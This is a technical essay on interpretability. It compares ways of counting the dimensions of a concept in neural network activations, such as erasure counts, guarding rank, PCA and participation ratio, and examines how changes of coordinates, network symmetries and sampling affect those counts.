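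### Finite samples and a real network

Real probes learn from limited data and stop at a threshold, so Jin and colleagues also ran the published procedure for direction of motion on artificial data. S was the sine and cosine of a random angle, and N was two-dimensional noise with the same variance. They used the same optimiser, number of training passes and stopping rule, which ends the procedure once R² falls below 0.1 or the average error exceeds 80 degrees. They ran each setting 20 times. The table shows how many runs accepted a second round.

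| Number of examples | No shear (a = 0) | Shear (a = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| 4,000 | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With 4,000 examples, the results match the algebra. Here S explains all of the target's variance, so the share left after one round is a² / (a² + (1 + a²)²). That gives 0.20 at a = 1, and the runs averaged 0.195. At a = 0.25 it gives about 0.05, which is below the threshold, and all 20 runs stopped after one round. The count also depends heavily on the threshold. The share can never exceed 0.20, so the R² cut-off of 0.3 in Joseph and colleagues' plot would have ended the procedure after one round for every one of these shears.

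The sheared runs also ran well past the theorem's two rounds. At a = 1 they averaged 5.75 accepted rounds, even though the researchers stopped every run at eight. Each round removes two directions, so the average count was more than eleven "dimensions" in a four-dimensional space. This probably happens because each new probe starts from random weights, and training barely corrects the weights on directions that earlier rounds have emptied. The next projection then tilts towards those empty directions and removes only part of what remains. The theorem's version avoids this by keeping every new direction at right angles to the old ones.

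With 500 examples, the shear makes no clear difference, because even the unsheared data often pass a second round. Small samples can therefore add rounds on their own. Joseph and colleagues had 392 clips of the moving ball, but their activations are very different from this four-dimensional example, so we cannot use the table to correct their counts. Jin and colleagues examine sample size further in an experiment relevant to how many dimensions erasure must remove.

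They then tested V-JEPA 2 itself, using photographs labelled by whether a hand is touching an object. They stretched the activations at layer 21 with fixed invertible maps, rescaled every entry to a standard variance, as analysts often do, and removed ten probe directions. After undoing the map, they measured how well a probe could still detect contact. The score was AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random image with contact above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

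After ten removals, AUROC was .599 without stretching. It rose to .666 when the map stretched its strongest direction twice as much as its weakest, and to .791 when the ratio was ten to one. Pure rotations made no difference, as expected, because they preserve right angles. When the researchers trained and tuned a new probe for each map on images from separate source videos, AUROC was .665 without stretching and .776 with it, and stretching gave the higher score in all 25 paired comparisons. Before any removal, the stretched and unstretched activations gave identical predictions, so stretching had not hidden or added any information.

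This is convincing evidence that the removal sequence in a real network depends on the coordinates. It does not measure how many dimensions contact has, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that it does. They describe the image experiments as exploratory because they had already evaluated 1,865 configurations on the official test data and had no untouched data left. The labels are also imperfect, because whether the dataset marks an object in the picture almost determines the answer. Jin and colleagues did not run the test on Joseph and colleagues' activations, so nobody knows how many of the 40 to 50 directions for motion come from this effect.

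### What the critique leaves standing

Jin and colleagues argue only against inferring from a high erasure count that a concept is intrinsically high-dimensional. They explicitly do not dispute the steering results. Moving V-JEPA 2's activations along the directions of 20 probes changes a held-out probe's output, and a theorem about shears cannot refute that. It also cannot refute Joseph and colleagues' finding that individual units respond to particular directions of motion and together cover the full circle. These results describe the activations in the coordinates the network actually uses.

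A defender of erasure counts can build on this by arguing that nobody shears a trained network before using it, so perhaps its own coordinates are the right ones for counting. Jin and colleagues accept this choice if the analyst declares it. They also prove that the count stays the same if the definition of a right angle changes along with the coordinates, though this leaves open whether training singles out one such definition. Even in fixed coordinates, the results above vary with the threshold, the number of examples and the strength of the original signal.

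The theorem does not support the broader claim that every count is a product of its procedure. The extra round in the sheared example is an error only because a single readout still recovers S and a rank-one edit still removes it.

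## The view that several different dimensions are each well defined

Reading a concept can take a different number of directions than removing it. On the third view, both numbers are dimensions of the concept, but they measure different things, so two methods that return different numbers may both be right.

### Which question each number answers

Jin and colleagues separate five quantities that they think nobody should report under the single name "dimension".

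| Quantity | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Generating dimension | How many hidden variables does the rule behind the labels use? |
| Sufficient linear dimension | How many linear readouts keep everything the activation says about the concept? |
| Cross-covariance rank (one-hot labels) | Along how many independent directions do the classes' average activations differ? |
| Guarding rank | How many directions does an edit have to change to hide the concept from a stated class of readers? |
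| Erasure count | How many rounds does a particular probe-and-remove procedure run before it stops? |

The first needs a story about how the data arose, such as the sum of features that Michaud and colleagues assume.

All five come from activations and labels, so they don't measure how the network uses the concept. Two networks could compute identical activations at one layer and then do different things with them. Finding out what a network does with its activations requires an intervention, such as DAS.

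### One label with dimensions zero, one and two

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent standard normal variables, let the activation be (X₁, X₂), and let the label be

Y = sign(X₁X₂)

The label is +1 when the two entries have the same sign and −1 otherwise. Four of the quantities take three different values here.

The cross-covariance rank is 0. Since X₁ times its own sign is |X₁|, the covariance of X₁ with the label is E[X₁Y] = E|X₁| · E[sign(X₂)]. The last factor is zero because X₂ is positive half the time. The same argument works for X₂.

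The erasure count is 0 if the probe minimises squared error. The two entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the probe's weights are proportional to the entries' covariances with the label. Those covariances are both zero, so the weights are too, and there is no first direction to remove.

The guarding rank for full independence is 1. Setting X₁ to zero leaves only X₂, and the label is +1 with probability one half whatever the value of X₂. Leaving the activation unchanged is not enough, because the two entries together determine the label.

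The sufficient linear dimension is 2, because the full activation determines the label but a single readout does not. A single readout gives only the line on which the activation lies. Any line that misses the origin crosses at least one axis, and the label flips where it crosses.

Like a password split between two people, the label can be read only with both halves, so destroying either half is enough to hide it. Anyone who claims that Y has one true dimension has to choose between the number of dimensions needed to read it and the number that must be removed to hide it, and the example offers no grounds for choosing.

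This view still allows for wrong answers. For example, sliced inverse regression returns zero dimensions here because the average activation is zero for both labels. Zero is the correct cross-covariance rank but an incorrect estimate of the sufficient linear dimension.

The erasure count of zero also depends on what the probe is trained to optimise. Let U = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and V = (X₁ − X₂)/√2, which are again independent standard normals. Since X₁X₂ = (U² − V²)/2, the label is +1 exactly when |U| is larger than |V|. A linear classifier that predicts +1 when U is above 0.674 and −1 otherwise is right 62.5 percent of the time, and no linear classifier does better. Removing the direction of U leaves V, and a classifier that predicts −1 when V is above 0.674 and +1 otherwise is equally accurate, so a second direction must be removed. The erasure count is therefore zero for a probe that minimises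 squared error and two for one that maximises accuracy. The guarding rank for full independence and the sufficient linear dimension don't involve a choice of probe, so they stay at one and two respectively.

### What a change of coordinates preserves

The quantities also differ in which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. The table covers rotations, invertible linear maps such as the shear, and smooth maps with smooth inverses, which can bend the space. "PCA count" means the number of principal components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance. The erasure count is the one obtained with orthogonal projection and a probe whose penalty treats all directions equally.

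| Quantity | Rotation | Any invertible linear map | Any smooth invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension | same | same | same |
| Linear span | same | same | can change |
| PCA count | same | can change | can change |
| Cross-covariance rank | same | same | can change |
| Sufficient linear dimension | same | same | can change |
| Guarding rank | same | same | can change |
| Erasure count | same | can change | can change |

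The middle column shows the most useful distinction between the quantities. An invertible linear map multiplies the cross-covariance matrix by an invertible matrix, which doesn't change its rank. The guarding rank doesn't change either, because undoing the map, applying the original edit and redoing the map amounts to an edit of the same rank. But the PCA count can change. Stretching the idealised weekday circle tenfold along one axis puts 99 percent of the variance in that direction, so with a 95 percent cutoff the count falls from two to one.

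A smoother relative of the PCA count behaves the same way. The *participation ratio*, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe as a soft count of the directions with nonzero variance, is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. In the toy network for grammatical number it is 2 before the shear and 9/7, or about 1.29, afterwards.

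Bending the space with a nonlinear map can change almost all of these dimensions. The map (x, y) → (x, y + x²) turns the horizontal axis into a parabola, which raises the dimension of its linear span from one to two. In the toy network, (s, n) → (s + n², n) raises the sufficient linear dimension from one to two, because recovering s now requires subtracting the square of the second entry from the first. In the product example, multiplying X₂ by e^X₁ gives the second entry a covariance of about 0.90 with the label, which raises both the cross-covariance rank and the guarding rank against least-squares readers from zero to one.

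Only the intrinsic dimension stays the same under all three kinds of map, but that doesn't make it the true dimension of a concept. It describes the shape of a cloud of activations and doesn't depend on labels, so it is the same for gender, tense and truth unless someone selects or averages the activations by concept. *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models* (2026) notes that most linguistic studies assign one estimate to a whole dataset, layer or experimental condition.

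### How neuroscientists dealt with conflicting counts

Neuroscientists face this problem too, because they record many neurons at once and treat their firing rates as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. In *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021) complained that the field lacked even a common terminology and proposed separating the intrinsic dimension from the *embedding dimension*. For an ideal shape, the embedding dimension is the dimension of its linear span. In practice, it is the number of principal components needed to reach a cutoff, often 80 percent of the variance. Warping a flat ring can raise its embedding dimension to three or more, though one angle still describes each point on it. The paper describes work in which Chaudhuri and colleagues found such a ring, twisted like an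 elastic band, in the activity of mouse cells that track head direction.

Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that the intrinsic dimension reflects which variables the neurons encode, and that the embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes them. The claim about embedding dimension is more speculative. In one version, different brain areas read different variables along directions at right angles to each other, though Jazayeri and Ostojic concede that direct evidence for this is lacking. The claim about intrinsic dimension works best where the encoded variable is obvious in advance. *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (2020) accepts the head-direction ring as a clear case but doubts whether other neural systems have such well-defined intrinsic dimensions.

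The number of principal components can be much larger than the number of underlying variables. De and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Common population codes produce extremely nonlinear neural manifolds*, considered neurons that each respond most to one preferred stimulus, with the response falling off around it in a bell-shaped curve. They proved that if the stimulus has D features, the number of principal components needed for 80 percent of the variance grows exponentially with D, and it can reach the thousands even when D is small. For example, the activity of neurons that encode heading forms a ring. If their curves are narrow, distant headings activate entirely different neurons, so the ring keeps bending into new directions. Recording more neurons or collecting more data doesn't remove the difference between the two numbers.

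Conflicting counts can also come from plain error, and Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, have an example with both causes at once. They trained artificial networks of 256 units on tasks borrowed from animal experiments. In one task, the network has to respond immediately in the direction of a stimulus. Two coordinates, the response angle and the time since the trial began, should describe its activity, which forms a bent cone. Four methods applied to the same trained network gave these counts:

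| Method | What it estimates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel analysis (PCA with a cutoff from shuffled data) | Embedding dimension | 7 |
| Two nearest neighbours | Intrinsic dimension | 7.03 |
| Maximum likelihood | Intrinsic dimension | 3.34 |
| Fadanni and colleagues' local method | Intrinsic dimension | 2.35 |

The two sevens are unrelated. The first is a reasonable embedding dimension, because the cone tilts through several directions. The second is a bad estimate of a number that should be about two. The method compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and noise dominates at that scale. After the researchers thinned out the data, the method gave 2.05.

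They then trained ten networks on each task. For the family of tasks that includes this one, their own estimate stayed between 2.2 and 2.6, while parallel analysis gave values from 3 to 11. This fits Jazayeri and Ostojic's proposal, since the task determines the variables but not how a particular network arranges them.

Separating the two quantities also made it possible to test an older claim. In recordings of about 10,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, responding to 2,800 photographs, a PCA count with a 95 percent cutoff gives about 1,200 dimensions. By De and Chaudhuri's argument, the activity could still lie on a simple curved surface with only two or three dimensions. Fadanni and colleagues looked for such a surface and found no sign of curvature. Their intrinsic estimates for two recordings were 215 and 189, with wide margins (roughly 110 to 245) that are still far above two or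 three.

Perich concludes that there is "likely no disagreement" between reports of high and low dimension. The analogy is a printed page folded into a paper crane. You have to unfold it to read the text, but you need the folded shape to see that it has wings. Which definition is most useful depends on what the experimenter wants to know. This seems right about the definitions, but it seems to understate measurement error slightly. The nearest-neighbour estimate of seven was wrong. Chun and colleagues also show that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is heavily biased when researchers sample few neurons or stimuli, so two laboratories can get different results even when they agree on what they are measuring.

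### Whether a plural answer can excuse any number

A critic could object that this view is too permissive, because someone can define a "dimension" to match whatever number a method returns. For example, Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to hide gender, and 35 would be the correct answer if "dimension" were defined as the number of rounds they ran.

The reply is that a useful quantity has to predict something besides its own measurement. A guarding rank of one predicts that some rank-one edit will defeat newly trained readers of the stated class on new data. A sufficient linear dimension of two predicts that a reader given the right two readouts will do as well as one given the whole activation. An intrinsic dimension of D predicts that, in small neighbourhoods, doubling the radius multiplies the number of points by about 2ᴰ. *Inverse regression for ridge recovery II* (2018) notes that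 applying a function to the responses (here, the labels) can only shrink the central subspace or leave it unchanged, so merging seven days into "weekday" and "weekend" should never raise the number of readouts required. An erasure count predicts that the next probe will fail, but not how few directions an edit could change.

The quantities also constrain one another. For Gaussian activations with no redundant entries,

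cross-covariance rank ≤ guarding rank for full independence ≤ sufficient linear dimension

which in the product example reads 0 ≤ 1 ≤ 2. The first inequality holds because an edit that makes the activation independent of the label also has to remove every direction of covariance with it. For the second, rescale the activations so that all directions have equal variance. Everything at right angles to the sufficient readouts is then independent of them, so deleting those readouts hides the label. Anyone who reports a guarding rank of three and a sufficient linear dimension of two for Gaussian activations has made a mistake. The assumption matters, though. In the exact seven-point week, one slightly tilted readout is sufficient while the cross-covariance rank is two.

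*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this kind on language models. The researchers generated 17-word sentences from a template with twelve slots, each with its own list of 50 words. In the freest dataset, they filled every slot independently. In the most constrained one, they drew words in fixed groups of four, which left only three independent choices. They expected the activations to have fewer dimensions when there were fewer choices, and also when they shuffled the words of each sentence, destroying its meaning.

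The first expectation held for both the intrinsic dimension and a PCA count with a 99 percent cutoff. The second held only for the intrinsic dimension. Shuffling the text lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the PCA count, which should not happen if both are rough measurements of the same number. Across the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the PCA count also grew in proportion to the number of entries in the activation vector, while the intrinsic dimension stayed in the tens or below.

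Lee and colleagues conclude that the PCA count tracks the surface variety of the text and the intrinsic dimension tracks its meaning. The shuffling results contradicted what they had originally expected for the PCA count, so this explanation is partly after the fact. A separate check supports the claim about surface variety. In seven of nine models, the PCA count correlated strongly with the compressed file size of the text (rank correlations of 0.86 or more), though in one small model the correlation was negative.

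The evidence about meaning gives weaker support for a specific count. Intrinsic dimension ranked the datasets correctly, but it differed by about 25 between the least and most constrained datasets, while the number of independent choices in their sentences differed by only nine. Lee and colleagues used the two-nearest-neighbour method, which estimated seven dimensions for the two-dimensional cone. They found that its estimates correlated highly with those from maximum likelihood, but that method also overestimated the cone's dimension.

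## Whether a trained network has a geometry that fixes the count

PCA counts and erasure counts depend on lengths and angles, so a shear or a stretch can change them. One defense of these counts is that a trained network comes with its own coordinates. But if an engineer could rewrite the network's weights to shear every activation without changing any output, the angles would depend on which version of the weights we had.

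### Same outputs, different angles

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this *gauge freedom*, a term from physics for a change of description that alters nothing observable. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. For any invertible matrix D, we can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹, and the result is the same:

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

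For example, if D is the toy network's shear, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) go from 90 degrees apart to 45 degrees apart.

Cain tried this on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The output scores changed by at most 0.000015, which is rounding error, while the cosine of the angle between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. About eight of each activation's ten nearest neighbours stayed the same.

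This experiment added D as an extra step after the last hidden layer, whose output goes only to a linear classifier. D can be absorbed into the existing weights on both sides only if the step that produces the activation is linear too. Cain's conclusion that representations are defined only up to an invertible linear map is therefore too general.

For the final activation of a language model, there is a theorem. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider models that give output y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the final activation for input x and g(y) is a vector for each possible output. GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT all have this form. Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives exactly the same probabilities. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, a and b, gives

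(g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

If f(x) has M entries, we can write this equation for M pairs of outputs. As long as the differences on each side are linearly independent, we can solve for f′(x) and get f′(x) = Af(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. This requires at least M + 1 possible outputs, and GPT-2's vocabulary is far larger than that.

A model's outputs determine its final activations up to an invertible linear map. Sufficient linear dimension, cross-covariance rank and guarding rank don't change under such maps, so any two models with identical outputs must agree on them at the final layer. The theorem doesn't guarantee agreement on PCA or erasure counts, or on any count at earlier layers. Separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs, though Roeder and colleagues present evidence that their representations get closer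 to a linear match with more data and larger networks.

### The residual stream

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose a test for the other layers. A quantity is a property of the function a model computes only if it stays the same under every weight change that the architecture allows without changing the output. The set of such changes depends on where in the network we read the activation.

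In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, the *residual stream* is the running list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads from it through linear maps and adds its result back. Before each read, a normalisation step rescales the activation. A common version, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square of the d entries (plus a tiny constant, omitted here):

N(h) = h / √(|h|²/d)

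A rotation Q doesn't change the length |h|, so N(Qh) = QN(h). We can therefore rotate everything written to the stream and undo the rotation wherever the stream is read, without changing the output. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved this and used it to compress language models by rotating activations onto their principal components and deleting the smallest ones.

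A shear doesn't work, because it changes the lengths of different activations by different factors. In the toy network it takes (1, 1) to (2, 1) and (1, −1) to (0, −1). If we normalise these and then undo the shear, both point the right way, but the first is 37 percent too short and the second 41 percent too long. Because the error varies between inputs, no fixed matrix can correct it.

Rotations change neither PCA counts nor erasure counts, so in the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer both counts pass Yao and colleagues' test. But multiplying the whole stream by a constant doesn't affect the output either, so analysts should state PCA cutoffs as shares of the variance and fix the overall scale before they penalise a probe's weights.

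LayerNorm, the older version that GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average entry. Adding the same number to every entry therefore doesn't change its output, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out. This allows some shears. For example, we could add 1,000 times the first entry of each activation to all 768 entries without changing GPT-2's output. But nearly all the variance would then lie in one direction, and the PCA count would fall to one. Subtracting each activation's average entry before counting prevents this.

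Normalisation layers usually also multiply each entry by a learned *gain*. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if we don't merge the gains into the neighbouring weights, the only rotations and reflections left are generally those that reorder entries and flip their signs. These also preserve lengths and angles, so they don't change the counts.

RMSNorm also narrows Roeder and colleagues' result. Before RMSNorm applies its gains, all normalised activations have the same length. If they are varied enough, the only linear maps that keep them all at that length are rotations and reflections. So when the gains are merged into the output weights, the final normalised activations of two RMSNorm transformers with identical outputs can differ only by a rotation or reflection.

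Defenders of erasure counts therefore have a good reply to the objection that the network's coordinates are arbitrary, but a count can be a fact about the network without being the dimension of the concept. Suppose the residual stream of an RMSNorm model contained the sheared activations (s + n, n). No permitted change would turn them back into (s, n), so the erasure count of two would be a stable fact about that model, even though the sufficient linear dimension and the guarding rank would both still be one.

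### Neurons and attention heads

A transformer's feedforward layers read from the stream, apply a nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, and then write to the stream. One such function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0). If we shear the inputs first, they become (0, −1) and (−2, −1), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0). The later weights then receive the same values for both inputs, so the shear has changed the network.

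Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible linear maps applied before each nonlinearity can be undone by another linear map after it. For ReLU, these maps can only reorder neurons and multiply each one by a positive number, which fixes the axes but not their scales. Multiplying one active neuron by 1,000 and dividing its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the output unchanged, but it can reduce a PCA dimension count to one. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) finds the same freedom to rescale in SwiGLU, a gated layer common in recent language models. Neither reordering nor rescaling changes the number of neurons that respond to a concept.

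An experiment by Godfrey and colleagues suggests that the axes matter in practice. Rotating the activations of ResNet-50, an image classifier, reduced the number of units that matched a human concept. Rotation did not have this effect in two networks that had no nonlinearity at the point where the activations were rotated.

Euclidean counts have the least support inside attention heads, which move information between tokens. A head computes a query vector q for one token and a key vector k for another, and uses their dot product q·k to set how much the first token attends to the second. Multiplying the first entry of every key by ten and dividing the first entry of every query by ten leaves q·k unchanged, but a stretch like this is enough to change the PCA count of the weekday circle. More generally, q·k stays the same if we multiply every query by any invertible matrix Λ and every key by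 the inverse of Λ's transpose.

Many recent models restrict this with *rotary position embeddings* (RoPE), which group the entries of queries and keys into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The product becomes q·R(τ)k, where τ is the distance between the tokens and R(τ) is the combined rotation. A change of coordinates must now preserve the product at every distance, so it has to commute with every R(τ), meaning that the two can be applied in either order. Within one pair, only rotations and rescalings commute with R(τ), and a change of coordinates can't mix pairs that turn at different speeds.

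*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that typical weights allow no other changes to queries and keys, apart from reordering the heads. In a head with 128 entries, this leaves 128 free numbers instead of 16,384. But each pair of entries can still have its own scale, so the number of dimensions PCA counts in the keys remains arbitrary. RoPE doesn't act on the values, the vectors that a head passes on, so they still allow any invertible map.

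| Where we read the activation | Changes that leave the output the same | PCA and erasure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, RMSNorm | Rotations and one overall scale | Fixed |
| Residual stream, LayerNorm | Similar, plus anything added equally to all entries | Fixed after subtracting each activation's average |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering, and a positive scale for each neuron | Not fixed |
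| Queries and keys without RoPE | Any invertible linear map | Not fixed |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | A rotation and a scale for each pair | Not fixed |
| Values | Any invertible linear map | Not fixed |

Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to the angles between them. Two versions of the weights that compute the same function could lead KeyDiff to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two keys by the average squared change in q·k when one key replaces the other. This distance compares keys by their effect on the computation, so it is the same in every equivalent version of the weights, and a PCA based on it would be too.

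Training returns one particular set of weights, and Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of those weights is real. But they argue that it describes one training run, so researchers should show that it is stable across runs before attributing it to anything more general. Training may well favour some geometries. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) argues that no standard optimiser treats equivalent weight settings alike. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that gradient descent can place independent concepts almost at right angles even though the training objective doesn't fix the angles. Both papers give a reason to take a network's own coordinates seriously, but neither establishes how many dimensions a concept has.

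### An inner product built from the vocabulary

We can choose an *inner product*, a rule that assigns lengths and angles, instead of relying on the network's own coordinates. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed one for the space of *unembeddings*, the vectors g(y) that a language model uses to score each token. In this space, the difference between "king" and "queen" represents a change of gender. They require concepts that can vary independently, such as gender and output language, to be at right angles, and call any inner product that satisfies this *causal*. According to the talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, they imposed this requirement themselves, and ordinary Euclidean geometry generally doesn't meet it.

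Their concrete version uses the covariance matrix C of the unembeddings, with every token in the vocabulary weighted equally:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

This is equivalent to *whitening*, which rescales the space so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction. It removes the ambiguity in Roeder and colleagues' theorem, because a change of coordinates A turns C into ACAᵀ, and the A's cancel in the inner product. A causal inner product also converts the direction used to read a concept into the direction used to change it, which links the two meanings of "direction".

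The evidence that this inner product is the right one is weak, because whitening produces near-right angles almost automatically. Suppose a model had d dimensions and exactly d + 1 tokens, with C invertible. After whitening, the difference between any two tokens would be exactly orthogonal to the difference between any other two, even for unrelated pairs such as "king" minus "queen" and "table" minus "seven". Real vocabularies are much larger, but random directions in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. In 2,048 dimensions, the width of the language model Gemma-2B, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.022, or 1.3 degrees from a right angle.

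Golechha and colleagues, whom Yao and colleagues cite, made this objection to the proposal and to a follow-up on categories of words. They found the same orthogonality for categories filled with unrelated objects, and for joy and sadness, which we would expect to point in opposite directions. It even appeared when they replaced the trained unembeddings with random ones. Right angles between concepts therefore can't confirm the causal inner product, though these results don't show that it is wrong.

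### Agreement in every coordinate system

Jin and colleagues show how to keep an erasure count the same when the coordinates change, for any choice of inner product. In their theorem, probe weights v and w are at right angles if vᵀGw = 0, where the matrix G is called the *metric*. With activations written as rows, a change of coordinates turns x into xA. If the metric changes to AᵀGA, and the probe and its penalty change to match, then each removal in one coordinate system corresponds to a removal in the other. Each probe has the same accuracy as its counterpart, and the procedure stops after the same number of rounds.

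The proof follows the procedure round by round. Weights w in the old coordinates become A⁻¹w in the new ones, and

(A⁻¹v)ᵀ(AᵀGA)(A⁻¹w) = vᵀGw

so the same pairs of weights are at right angles. The first removal therefore deletes corresponding information in both systems, the next probe starts from corresponding activations, and so on.

The covariance matrix of the activations is a convenient choice for G because it automatically changes in the required way. Two sets of weights are then at right angles when their readouts are uncorrelated, a condition that doesn't depend on coordinates. In the sheared toy network, the first round removes s and leaves (n, n), so the count is one. In Jin and colleagues' eight-dimensional test, the covariance-based count stayed at two however much they stretched the space.

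The guarantee can fail in practice. Analysts often stabilise an estimated covariance matrix by mixing in some of the identity matrix, which reintroduces the original Euclidean geometry and generally breaks the agreement. An ordinary penalty on large weights also breaks it unless the analyst transforms the penalty along with the coordinates.

The theorem would, however, make a count of two just as consistent across coordinate systems. Suppose we treat ordinary right angles in the sheared coordinates as the correct ones. In the unsheared coordinates, the readouts s and s + 2n then count as perpendicular. Removing s leaves s + 2n, from which a new probe can still partly predict s, so the count is two there as well. The count is the same in all coordinate systems once we fix a metric, but these two metrics give different counts.

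Covariance depends on the texts used to compute it, so a different collection of texts can change the count, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that it is the correct metric for concepts. The causal inner product depends on the vocabulary instead. Weighting common tokens more heavily than rare ones would give another inner product that is equally independent of coordinates. Choosing among these metrics requires a reason to care about what a particular one measures, such as variation in a certain kind of text or the effect on attention.

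## Counts from variance and from labels

Once an analyst has chosen a coordinate system, PCA gives the variance along each principal direction, from largest to smallest. These variances are the *eigenvalues* of the covariance matrix. With 768 entries per activation and plenty of data, nearly all 768 eigenvalues will be above zero, so the analyst needs a rule for discounting the small ones to get a useful dimension.

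### From a list of variances to one number

Suppose an activation has five uncorrelated entries with variances 9, 4, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 16. The first direction accounts for 56 percent of the total, the first two for 81 percent, the first three for 87.5 percent and the first four for 94 percent. A threshold of 80 percent therefore gives two dimensions, and a threshold of 90 percent gives four. The participation ratio doesn't need a threshold:

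(9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1)² / (81 + 16 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 256/100 = 2.56

If D eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. Adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes the ratio, as Chun and colleagues point out, but raises the matrix's rank to D + 1.

Tripling one of the last three entries raises its variance from 1 to 9. The activation still carries the same information, but all three counts change, and not all in the same direction.

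| Variances | 80% threshold | 90% threshold | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.56 |
| 9, 9, 4, 1, 1 (one entry tripled) | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 (every entry standardised) | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The last row shows a common remedy, dividing every entry by its standard deviation before counting. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) does this when comparing the answers of 12,442 survey respondents with those that two language models produced in their place. The total variance differed between people and models, and standardising the 15 answers kept that difference out of the participation ratio.

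Standardising works for a survey because each answer is a natural unit, but it is riskier for activations. Suppose two uncorrelated entries have variances 9 and 4. Standardising them gives a participation ratio of 2. After a 45-degree rotation, both entries have variance 6.5 and their correlation is 0.38, so standardising gives 1.74. The ordinary participation ratio is 1.74 with or without the rotation. In the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer with merged gains, rotations are exactly the changes that leave the network's output unchanged, so standardising there makes a well-defined count depend on an arbitrary choice of axes.

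### Too few samples and too much noise

Even with the coordinates and the formula fixed, a small sample can give the wrong number. Suppose activations are Gaussian and vary equally in 50 directions. By chance, some directions will look more variable than others in a finite sample, and the participation ratio treats that unevenness as real. With P inputs, it comes out at roughly

50P / (P + 51)

which is 25 for 50 inputs and 45 for 500.

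Chun and colleagues trace this bias to repeated use of the same data. The ratio's numerator and denominator are both averages of products of activation entries, and the usual estimate includes products in which the same input or neuron appears twice. Their correction averages only the products whose inputs and neurons are all different. It leaves a small bias, because dividing one unbiased estimate by another doesn't give an unbiased result.

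They tried both versions on Llama 3, with up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages and one activation of 4,096 entries per sentence. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was far too low, but it still showed the right overall pattern across layers, rising towards the middle of the network and then falling. They only had to correct for the choice of sentences, because researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network. Uncorrected participation ratios are therefore safer for comparing layers on the same inputs than for stating how many dimensions a layer has.

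Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) computes the ratio from activations averaged over many contexts, and each average retains some noise that adds about the same variance in every direction. If we put the five variances above into a 768-dimensional space and add noise with a variance of only 0.05 in each direction, the participation ratio rises from 2.56 to about 29. In that paper, the variance behind the noise differed by a factor of seven hundred between training runs, so uncorrected comparisons between runs could mostly have reflected noise. Splitting the contexts into two halves and using the covariance between them corrects for this, because independent noise cancels on average.

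### The ceiling that labels impose

PCA doesn't use labels, so none of these counts is specific to one concept. One can use labels by averaging the activations for each value of the concept and running PCA on the averages. *Linear discriminant analysis* (LDA) finds the directions along which those averages differ most relative to the spread within each class.

Both methods can find at most K − 1 dimensions for a concept with K values, the same limit that applies to the cross-covariance rank. If a share pₖ of the inputs has value k and average activation μₖ, and μ is the overall average, then the columns of the cross-covariance matrix for one-hot labels are pₖ(μₖ − μ). These columns add up to zero, so the class averages differ in at most K − 1 dimensions. LDA rescales the differences by the spread within classes, which can change their directions but can't add dimensions.

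The same limit applies to a linear probe that computes one score for each of K classes and picks the highest. Only the differences between scores matter, so we can subtract the last class's weights from every class's weights without changing the probe's predictions. This sets the last class's weights to zero, so the probe needs only K − 1 readouts of the activation.

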